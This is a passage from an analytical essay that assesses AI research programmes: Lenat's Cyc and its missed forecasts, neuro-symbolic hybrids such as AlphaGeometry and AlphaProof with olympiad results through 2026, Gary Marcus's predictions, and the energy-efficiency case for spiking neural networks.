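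Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, set out the plan with unusual precision. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. A person could encode about one paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, that makes

$$\frac{30{,}000 \text{ paragraphs}}{200 \text{ paragraphs per person-year}} = 150 \text{ person-years}$$

which a team of 15 could finish in the decade they allowed. They also listed what they would do if each milestone failed. If they couldn't represent one example of each of the roughly 400 kinds of article within a few years, they would "rethink the entire project".

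The team soon decided that Cyc needed the knowledge encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, rather than the contents of the encyclopedia itself. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples: people must be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table isn't a table. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would start reading ordinary text, making it easier to add more knowledge, which would further improve its reading. He called this priming the knowledge pump.

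Cyc went wrong in much the same way as the clinic's rules, but on a larger scale. At one point its rules implied that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because someone had entered the fact that bronze stays bronze in any state, but nobody had added that a statue has to keep its shape.

Yuxi Liu's archival history of Cyc (2025), on the site neonvagabond.xyz, collects Lenat's forecasts and the figures that leaked out of his company, Cycorp.

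| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of a desk encyclopedia encoded in about ten years | The team changed its target. By 1995 it had spent about 100 person-years on a million assertions. |
| 1989–90 | The pump primed by 1995, and by about 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Neither happened. |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | Cyc was still not reading and learning by itself in 2025. |
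| 2001 | 10 million assertions entered during 2002, 100 million in total by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | Cyc had about 30 million assertions in 2022. |

Press reports in the late 1990s predicted general intelligence in 2020 or 2025. In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done and turned to selling it. The claims that gave a date for overtaking the mainstream are all rated "stalled".

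A forecaster could have doubted the 1995 deadline when Lenat set it. His team estimated in 1989 that it had captured 0.1% of common sense and would need between 10% and 50% before the system could learn mostly on its own. That required at least a hundredfold increase in about six years. A rewrite around 1990 then erased some of the progress, and the 1995 total was again about a million.

Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was 13 times the 1985 estimate, though for a different and larger task. Liu calculates that the number of assertions doubled every six years. At that rate, it would reach 100 million in about 2032, 25 years later than Lenat's date.

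The cost per assertion is a better test of the pump. If Lenat was right, each new assertion should have become far cheaper as the knowledge base grew. The cost fell from about $5 per assertion between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Liu points out that most manufacturers would expect similar gains from practice alone, and that the later assertions probably came from business rules customers had already written down.

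About half of Cycorp's early funding came from the US military and intelligence agencies. Its Terrorism Knowledge Base (2004 to 2008) recorded more than 6,500 attacks and let analysts ask questions in near-ordinary English. From 2007 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

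Cyc's common sense was useful there, but such examples are scarce. Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses were standard database and expert-system jobs of the kind Oracle and IBM also sold, and found no evidence that its general knowledge gave it an advantage. Lenat's best counter-evidence came from the Cleveland project, which needed 120,000 new assertions, although 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This shows that Cyc reused its knowledge, but Cycorp never published a comparison to show whether a system without that knowledge would have given worse answers.

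### The defence of hand-written knowledge

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) criticized machine learning for finding correlation instead of causation, needing huge amounts of data and being unable to explain its results, and offered Cyc as the alternative. Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, made a more careful case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They argued that language models learn to produce plausible answers, which may not be correct, while a symbolic system can show every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact. They wanted to combine the two approaches.

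The claim of transparency holds up for a single answer, because anyone can read the chain of rules that led to it, and no language model offers as reliable a record. The claim is weaker for the system as a whole. By 2010 Cyc had over 20,000 "microtheories", bundles of assertions that hold in a particular context, and some sat 50 levels deep in the hierarchy. Even a trained specialist could need several minutes to work out where a new fact belonged. A readable chain of reasoning also does not protect against a bad rule, as the melted statue showed.

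No logic can be expressive enough for anything people say and also have an engine that is fast and finds every valid conclusion. Lenat chose expressiveness for Cyc and gave up on finding every conclusion. Cycorp then added over 1,000 specialised engines to make up for the slowness of the general one, and in 2010 switched the general one off because the system ran faster without it. So Cyc's failure to prove a statement was never evidence that the statement was false. The conclusions it did reach were not certain either, since nearly all its assertions were true only "by default".

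Another defence, that these programmes stopped too early, is somewhat plausible for expert systems, which lost research funding within a few years. It is much less so for the Fifth Generation, which got its full ten years and one more to finish up, or for Cyc, which got four decades. Neural networks also took a long time to succeed, but their supporters could point to error rates on public tests that fell as the networks and data sets grew, while Cyc had no comparable record of improvement.

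Critics may have used the wrong tests, but Cycorp was free to choose its own. In 2016 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who favours symbolic methods, urged the team to demonstrate any task at which Cyc "visibly shines". The team never took part in public benchmarks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is sympathetic to the approach but describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm" and suggests that Cyc's closed design may be to blame. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" and admitted that he had never managed to use it.

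Lenat made one prediction that others could test. In 1995 he discussed the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the police. Lenat wrote that statistics about words do not resolve such questions, and that a program needs to know something about police and demonstrators first. He was right that it needs the knowledge, but language models acquire it by predicting text, and they now handle sentences like this routinely. They also avoid most of the mistakes that Lenat and Marcus collected in 2023, such as a chatbot's failure to tell whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. This is the most damaging evidence against Cyc, because the project rested on the belief that people would have to write common sense down by hand.

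In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus no longer defends Cyc as a replacement for language models. He defends only its goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense. He and Lenat claimed that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine language models with formal reasoning, but they gave no date. With a deadline of 2033, ten years after they made the claim, its score is "open".

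### Where exact rules still win

Symbolic methods do best when people can state the whole problem exactly. Suppose a school must fit three exams into a morning and an afternoon slot, and for every pair of exams, some student takes both. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, might start by putting exam A in the morning. B and C must then both go in the afternoon, but they share a student, so the solver goes back and tries A in the afternoon, which fails for the same reason. This proves that no timetable exists, which is more useful to the school than knowing only that nobody has found one.

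Larger problems work the same way. Forty exams and ten slots allow $10^{40}$ timetables, far too many to check individually, but finding one clash early can rule out an enormous number of them. This doesn't require common sense because the conditions are complete, so problems like the rusty car don't arise.

| Tool | What it does | What language models now do alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Returns every record that meets a condition | Turn a plain question into a formal query |
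| Constraint solver | Finds values that satisfy all the conditions, or proves that there are none | Solve small puzzles directly, and write the conditions for larger ones |
| Planner | Finds a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal | Draft everyday plans in ordinary language, with no guarantee that every step is possible |
| Theorem prover or proof checker | Searches for a proof, or checks each step of one | Find proofs, often harder ones than symbolic search can reach |

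Databases, solvers and planners remain the standard tools when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the conditions are known. Theorem proving has changed more, because neural networks now do much of the search while symbolic programs still check the proofs. On its own, symbolic AI therefore rates as "niche", though some of its niches are very large. Combining it with a language model doesn't remove all errors, since if the model misreads a question when writing a database query, the database will return an exact answer to the wrong question.

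## Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, search or checking. A language model that writes a database query is part of one. Some researchers expect such hybrids to replace neural networks that work alone. Gary Marcus has argued for them since 2001 and now says that events have proved him right. Whether that is true depends mostly on which combinations count as neuro-symbolic, since the term covers some very different systems.

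### Four ways to combine them

Take the school timetable with forty exams and ten slots again.

A neural network can guide a symbolic search. In exam timetabling, for example, a network trained on old timetables can suggest which exam to place next, while the constraint solver works as it would without the network. The answer is just as reliable and should arrive sooner. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat a Go grandmaster in this way. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* explains, so AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth exploring.

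A language model can call a tool or write code. For example, if a head teacher emails that the hall is closed on Friday, the model can turn this into a condition, run the solver and write a reply. Code helps most when the work is long and repetitive. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between three pegs, takes at least $2^8 - 1 = 255$ moves with eight rings. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, describes an Apple study in which models that could not use code failed at eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting models write a program.

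A symbolic program can check what a network produces. For example, a model writes a whole timetable, a short program looks for clashes, and the model tries again if there are any. This works even if the model is usually wrong, as long as it is sometimes right and checking takes little compute. Proof checkers do the same job in mathematics.

Developers can also build logic into the network, which is much harder. Gradient descent needs slopes, and a rule that is simply kept or broken has none. LeCun gave this as his reason for doubting hybrids, in a post that Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, quotes. Logic tensor networks get around the problem by letting a statement be partly true. Suppose the network puts exam A in the Monday morning slot to degree $a$, and exam B to degree $b$. One way to score the rule that they must not both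 be there is

$$t = 1 - ab$$

If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, the rule is only 0.28 true. The slope with respect to $a$ is $-0.8$, so training can raise the score by lowering $a$. The network learns to avoid clashes this way, but its next timetable may still contain some. Solvers, tools and checkers stay exact because they sit outside the network, where gradient descent doesn't change them.

### AlphaGeometry, step by step

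*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves theorems about plane figures, such as the theorem that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. Its deduction engine applies rules, and a small transformer suggests new points to draw.

1. A person translates the problem into a special geometry language.
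2. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until nothing new follows. This is the forward chaining of the clinic system. It does not reach the goal.
3. The language model reads the problem and proposes one addition: let D be the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine runs again with D in the picture. BD equals DC, AB equals AC, and AD belongs to both halves, so the two small triangles have the same three sides and therefore the same angles. That proves the theorem.
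5. If the engine gets stuck again, the model proposes another point. One problem from 2015 needed three. The loop stops after 16 rounds.

Some of the engine's steps are algebra. If it has found that four lengths satisfy $a - b = b - c$ and $d - c = a - d$, it rearranges these as $2b = a + c$ and $2d = a + c$ and concludes that $b = d$. People find such steps tedious and language models very easily get them wrong, but the engine does them all in seconds.

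Choosing a helpful point is hard for a rule-based program because the options are endless. The model learned to do it without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on each, and traced its conclusions back to the facts they needed. Some proofs needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, as with D above, and the model was trained to add that point when given the theorem. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9% of the proofs contained such a point.

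They also tested what each part contributed, on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules of thumb proposing points | 18 |
| Engine, with the specially trained model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

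The combination clearly beats its parts, but the gain depended on which model was paired with the engine. GPT-4 added one problem to the engine's total, while the trained model added eleven. The advantage also depends on how hard the problems are. On a broader set of 231 geometry problems, which included textbook exercises, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written rules of thumb solved 92.2%. The geometry language could express only about three quarters of the olympiad's geometry problems, leaving out those on inequalities, for example.

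### The mathematical olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. It is the best available test of hybrids because its problems are new each year and both hybrids and purely neural systems have attempted them.

| Year | System | Method | Conditions | Score (of 42) |
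|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Networks that guide a symbolic search, with exact checking | People translated the problems. AlphaProof took two to three days on each one it solved. | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | Language model writing ordinary prose | Official problem text, contest time limit, official graders | 35 |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | Language model writing ordinary prose | Contest time limit, no tools. Three former IMO medallists graded it. | 35 |
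| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | Language model | No human help, official grading | 42 |
| 2026 | Celia agent (Huawei) | Agent that puts problems into formal terms and calls symbolic tools | Official invitation | 42 |

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. A transformer with three billion weights takes in what remains to be proved and suggests next steps. Lean carries out or rejects each step and returns what is left to prove. A tree search uses the network's estimates of difficulty to decide which branch to explore. When the search finds a proof, the network trains on it. Training deducts one point for each step, so the network learns to prefer short proofs.

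When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof also trained while trying to solve it. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, and learned from those before returning to the original. It solved 33% of past olympiad problems outside geometry with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% with 500 chip-days per problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems, and the systems' combined score of 28 was one point short of gold. Gary Marcus was delighted, but he called the human translation of the problems into formal language "a kind of cheat".

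Google fixed that problem the next year by dropping the formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the new system worked from the official text to a finished proof in ordinary language. According to The Decoder, it had no external tools or symbolic aids. OpenAI matched the score. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the method was not narrow or specific to the task. Willison also quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said the company had turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it wanted to work on general reasoning.

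These models were unreleased, and Google had given its system a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. The best publicly available models scored just under 40% on the same problems, according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions.

A year later the contest was almost too easy for AI. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that the model with the perfect score, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of the company's new models. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Huawei used a hybrid, which *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (钟, 2026) describes as an agent built for competitions that could call programs for symbolic calculation and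 geometric drawing.

Such tools were not essential. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) tested eight models on the 2026 problems with no internet access and no tool except one for submitting answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Cline, which makes a coding tool, used AI graders and kept each model's best attempt at each problem, so its scores are generous. They are also noisy, since Cline gave Kimi K3 a 35 while an investor's test, described by InternetUA, gave the same model a 42.

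Hybrids therefore led at the olympiad for about a year. Results since then contradict the view that neural networks need symbolic help to reason rigorously, at least on problems of this length. Such help may still be useful, because the olympiad can't measure any advantage beyond its maximum score of 42.

### What the proof checker adds

Lean's kernel is a program that verifies every step of a Lean proof, so the proof doesn't need a competent human to check it, as a prose proof does. During AlphaProof's training, the kernel checked attempts at 80 million formal problems, far more than human graders could have marked. During the contest, it also ruled out wrong answers. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so DeepMind had a language model guess hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

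The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what people intended. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A translator who picks the wrong kind of number can end up with a valid proof of a different theorem. Hubert and colleagues point out that this did no harm in training, since a badly translated problem is still a problem to practise on. In the contest, a mistranslation would have invalidated the solution, so experts translated the problems by hand.

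Checking proofs matters more in research than at the olympiad. Contest problems come with known solutions and practised graders, but a new theorem may have only a few qualified readers, who may need months to check it. Cline notes that models can now solve many of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. When a proof passes Lean, mathematicians no longer have to check each step. They still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and decide whether the result is interesting.

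The credit a proof checker deserves depends on when it is used. If a language model finds a proof in prose and someone later translates it into Lean, the checker confirms the proof but plays no part in finding it. AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search, so it could not have found its proofs without Lean.

### NetHack and robots

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, builds a new dungeon each time it is played, so players can't memorise the map. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a hand-written program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1, Marcus reported in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He suspected that understanding objects and how they relate helps in the game, and that networks trained on examples lacked this understanding.

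That may be right, but the winner contained no neural network. It used only symbolic AI, in a game whose rules programmers could write down, so its win supports hybrids only indirectly. The result is also five years old and came before developers began using language models as agents, so we can't assume that hand-written programs would still win in 2026.

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes more direct evidence from a 2026 Tufts University study that tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. The puzzle is close to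 an ideal case for a planner, though, and Marcus concedes that the researchers built the hybrid for this task.

Hybrids can also learn from less data. Jiayuan Mao, who trained at MIT, used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object was behind the green one. She told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) makes this data efficiency its main argument for hybrids. The argument is good for systems trained from scratch, but weaker when a general model has already learned about objects from the internet, because the user then needs few examples of their own.

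### Marcus's predictions and the replies

In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus called deep learning a terrific tool for recognising things but the wrong one for thought in general. He expected symbols to play a vital role in abstract reasoning. He also wrote that deep learning had no obvious way of taking in basic facts like "dogs have noses". This claim was testable and turned out to be wrong, since language models learn such facts from text.

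His 2022 article for Nautilus claimed that deep learning might already be approaching a point of diminishing returns from scale. It gave four reasons to prefer hybrids:

- Much of the world's knowledge exists only in symbolic form.
- Neural networks struggle even with arithmetic.
- Symbols are better at exact operations.
- Nobody can see why a network decides as it does.

The first two no longer hold up well, given what models now learn from text and how they perform at the olympiad. The third is still a good reason to give a model a calculator. The fourth is still broadly true of the network, even with a calculator.

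OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered with a joke about "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that systems built on human insight keep losing to systems that use more compute for search and learning. He told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake.

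AlphaGeometry's results give some support to both sides. The system solved 25 problems using learned suggestions, compared with 18 using hand-written rules of thumb, as Sutton would expect. But it still used explicit rules for the laws of geometry, and the engine that applied them solved 14 problems without any network.

In March 2024, Marcus reviewed his 2022 article in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental* and marked most of its claims "still true". Many were hard to get wrong. For example, the claim that "Current deep-learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors" has no date or measure, and it will probably be true of any AI system for a long time.

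In July 2024 he finally gave a deadline, predicting that the generative AI bubble would begin to burst within 12 months, but it didn't. In his July 2025 essay he quoted the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote that funding had "continued to accelerate", and he called Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, perhaps the most expensive in history. The July 2024 article also said that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work". A year later a model wrote five complete olympiad proofs, which seems hard to do without that ability.

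Marcus has a better case on scaling. By 2025 he carefully defined it as adding data and compute to a model's initial training, and much of the recent progress has come from elsewhere, notably from the reasoning models that Epoch AI credits with faster gains. This supports his claim that scaling alone would not be enough, but not his claim about what was missing, since developers make reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning on the same transformers. Marcus replies that these models try several solutions and combine the results, which he regards as borrowing from symbolic AI. Sutton's essay lists search among the methods that win, so both men can cite the technique as support.

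### What counts as a hybrid

The broad definition includes any language model that runs code. Marcus's 2025 essay quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neuro-symbolic. Belle and Marcus describe the field as a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) and call it the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

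The narrow definition requires logic inside the network. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, IBM's Asim Munawar says that linking separate neural and symbolic systems is "not the right approach", and that IBM's own design makes them a single system. AlphaGeometry does not meet that standard. LeCun told the same magazine that networks "absolutely" do not need a special mechanism for symbols, but he does want them to reason, and said people could call this neuro-symbolic if they liked.

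Marcus used both a broad and a narrow definition of hybrid systems in 2018, so he did not widen his definition only once the narrow one seemed likely to fail. One of his papers from that year called deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, which describes tool use well. His Nautilus article of the same year complained that researchers refused to put symbolic expressions and operations on variables into their models, and tool use does not address that complaint.

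The broad definition can be stretched until it excludes nothing. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus declared Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a victory for neuro-symbolic AI. A leak of its source code had revealed a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he recognised as classical if-then rules. Almost all software contains if-then rules, so by this standard any app built around a language model is a hybrid. He also wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic and not because of scaling, but he gave no comparison to support this. Trinh and colleagues made such a comparison by keeping the engine, changing the model and counting the problems solved. The same test for Claude Code would run its rules with a much weaker language model.

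The same dispute over credit arose in 2019, when an OpenAI robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* describes how Marcus pointed out that a conventional algorithm had worked out the moves, while the neural network only controlled the fingers. Others replied that the network could have learned the moves too with more training. Both were probably right. At the olympiad, networks similarly took over work that symbolic programs had done the year before.

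If tool use counts as a hybrid, the hybrid view has largely won, because leading AI agents routinely write and run code. Its score is "absorbed" rather than "overtook" because the system at the centre is still a transformer trained by gradient descent, and the tools are mostly programs that already existed. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, in which a symbolic program does a fixed share of the reasoning, rate as "niche".

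If the symbols have to be inside the model, the hybrid view has not won. The language models that took gold in 2025 had no separate machinery for logic, and designs that have it, such as logic tensor networks, have not led any major benchmark. Marcus set no deadline in 2018. Allowing ten years, as for his claim with Lenat, puts the deadline in December 2028, so the formal score is "open", though it would be "stalled" if the deadline were today.

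## Spiking neural networks and neuromorphic chips

The units in a spiking neural network send brief all-or-nothing pulses over time, as nerve cells do, instead of continuous numbers. Engineers usually build neuromorphic chips, which have artificial neurons and synapses, to run these networks on little power.

The case for spiking neural networks and neuromorphic chips rests mostly on energy efficiency. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Sustainable AI* that the human brain runs on about 20 watts with roughly 100 trillion connections. In the 1990s the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass called spiking networks the "third generation" of neural networks, after the perceptron and networks of units with smooth activation functions. The name implied that spiking networks would take over, but not when.

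### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The most common model of a spiking neuron keeps a running total called the membrane potential. Incoming spikes change the total, some of it leaks away at every time step, and the neuron fires when the total reaches a threshold. In the version that Fono and colleagues give, the potential $u$ at step $t$ is

$$u(t) = \beta\,u(t-1) + \sum_j w_j\,s_j(t) - \theta\,s(t)$$

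Here $s_j(t)$ is 1 if input neuron $j$ fires at that step and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight of the connection, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the potential left after the leak. The neuron's output $s(t)$ is 1 if the sum of the first two terms reaches the threshold $\theta$. When that happens, the neuron subtracts $\theta$ from its total.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and one input with a weight of 0.4 fires at every step. The potential is 0.4 after the first step and 0.76 after the second. At the third it reaches 1.084, so the neuron fires, and subtracting the threshold leaves a potential of 0.084. With a weight of 0.09 the neuron would never fire, because the potential levels off at 0.9, where the leak cancels each new input.

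A unit in an ordinary neural network multiplies every input by a weight. In a spiking network, each input is either a spike or nothing, so the chip adds the weight when a spike arrives and otherwise does nothing. But one spike carries very little information, so the network usually needs several time steps to produce an answer. Most spiking networks use rate coding, in which three spikes in five steps stand for 0.6. In others, a neuron fires earlier to represent a larger number. This timing code needs fewer spikes but is more sensitive to noise.

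### Training through a step

Spiking neurons, like the on-off units of the 1960s, give gradient descent no slope to follow, because their output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. In the example, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.41 still produces a spike at the third step, but lowering it to 0.36 removes that spike.

One remedy is the surrogate gradient. The network uses the real step to compute an answer, but when the training program works backwards, it replaces the step with a smooth curve and uses that curve's slope. At a potential of 1.084, a standard S-shaped curve centred on the threshold has a slope of about 0.25, so the program calculates as if a little more potential would have produced a little more spike. This is false, but the resulting slope usually moves the weights in a useful direction. The program must trace the error back through every time step as well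 as every layer, so training on long runs takes a lot of computation. Fono and colleagues note that researchers have chosen the curve mostly by trial and error.

The other remedy is conversion. Developers train an ordinary network, then replace each unit with a spiking neuron whose firing rate represents the unit's output. Over five steps, outputs of 0.6 and 0.63 both become three spikes, and the neuron needs 100 steps to represent 0.63 exactly. Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*, describe converted networks as less accurate than the originals and wasteful with spikes.

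Both remedies depend on the mainstream method's way of learning. Other learning rules, closer to biology, strengthen or weaken a connection according to the timing of the spikes at its two ends. These rules have given worse results on ordinary digital hardware.

### The energy claim, with numbers

For each connection, a conventional network does one multiply-accumulate: it multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a total. *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a common set of figures for chips with 45-nanometre features. A 32-bit multiply-accumulate costs 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which the multiplication takes 3.7 and the addition 0.9. A spiking network pays only the 0.9, but pays it for every spike. If it runs for $T$ time steps and a fraction $r$ of its neurons fire at each step, then

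$$\frac{E_{\text{spiking}}}{E_{\text{conventional}}} = \frac{0.9\,T r}{4.6}$$

With four steps and a spike rate of 15%, each connection carries 0.6 spikes on average and uses 0.54 picojoules, 8.5 times less than in the conventional network. By this count, the spiking network uses less energy as long as $Tr$, the average number of spikes per connection, stays below 5.1. Many of the field's energy claims come from calculations like this one.

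Engineers who care about energy rarely run conventional networks at 32 bits, though. *SpikeAD* (2026), which presents a spiking network for detecting small objects, puts an 8-bit multiply-accumulate at 0.3 picojoules and a 32-bit integer addition at 0.1. Those figures cut the spiking network's advantage in the example from 8.5 times to 5. Conventional networks can also skip inputs that are zero, which are common because many units turn every negative number into zero. If 80% of inputs are zero, the conventional network uses an average of 0.06 picojoules per connection. The spiking network uses the same amount, since it performs 0.6 additions per connection at 0.1 picojoules each. Neither figure includes the energy needed to read from memory.

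*Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware* (Davidson and Furber, 2021) included the energy used by memory. Its unit was the energy of one addition, about 60 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). To update one neuron, a conventional chip reads the neuron's total from memory (5 units), multiplies (5), adds (1) and writes the new total back (1), using 12 units in all. A spiking chip skips the multiplication and uses 7 units, but it uses them for every spike, so it saves energy only below 12/7, or about 1.7, spikes per value. Davidson and Furber say that a write takes about as much energy as a read, yet they count it as 1 unit. Counting it as 5 raises the totals to 16 and 11 and lowers the break-even point to about 1.5. A neuron that fires only once or twice can hardly signal by its rate, and they concluded that most rate-coded networks would save no energy.

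Another advantage of conventional chips is that the numbers they need are known in advance, so they can fetch a weight once and use it many times. Spikes arrive in an unpredictable order and often force a new read. Fono and colleagues show the effect with a 2023 analysis of a network shaped like AlexNet. A spiking network running for one time step breaks even with a well-optimised conventional chip at about 0.4 spikes per connection.

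In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) made the comparison fairer still by pairing each spiking network with a conventional network of the same structure and equivalent precision. A spiking neuron that runs for $T$ steps can fire from 0 to $T$ times, so it can express $T+1$ values. A conventional unit needs only $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil$ bits to represent them, or three bits for five steps. Assuming energy use typical of neuromorphic chips, a five-step spiking network had to keep its spike rate below 5.7% to use less energy than its conventional counterpart.

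| What the comparison includes | Conventional rival | Break-even (spikes per connection) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 32-bit | 5.1 |
| Arithmetic only | 8-bit | 3.0 |
| Arithmetic and memory, Davidson and Furber | 8-bit weights, no data reuse | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic only | 8-bit, skipping the 80% of inputs that are zero | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic and memory, Fono and colleagues | Optimised for data reuse | 0.4 |
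| Arithmetic, memory and data movement, Yan and colleagues | Matched 3-bit twin | 0.29 |

Yan and colleagues estimate that a typical spiking network in the literature runs for four steps at a 10% spike rate, or 0.4 spikes per connection. At that level, it easily outperforms a conventional network in the cases at the top of the table but does worse in those at the bottom.

Some careful studies still find that spiking networks use less energy. Lemaire and colleagues included memory reads, which dominated the total, and still estimated that spiking networks used six to eight times less energy on three tasks. Their conventional baseline worked at 32 bits and did not reuse data, so the estimate is weak evidence of an advantage over an optimised one. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It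 simulated a spiking accelerator, LoAS, and a conventional one that also exploits zeros, SparTen. LoAS used 2.6 to 4.5 times less energy on two image networks.

The disagreement probably comes down to the energy needed to send one spike across a chip. A lone spike needs an address and routing, while a dense stream of numbers doesn't. Yan and colleagues first used a figure from Intel's first Loihi chip, where a spike takes 12 times as much energy per bit as dense data, and the spiking network won only one of 12 image tests. When they set the two energy figures equal, it won all 12. LoAS belongs to a group of designs that reduce the energy needed per spike. Yan and colleagues' 5.7% threshold therefore applies to chips like the first Loihi, and a better chip could raise it.

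### The chips and their promises

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to build electronics that would match a mammal's brain in function, size and power use. IBM, one of the contractors, said in 2011 that its long-term goal was a system with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would draw one kilowatt and fit into two litres. The goal was measurable, but IBM set no date for reaching it.

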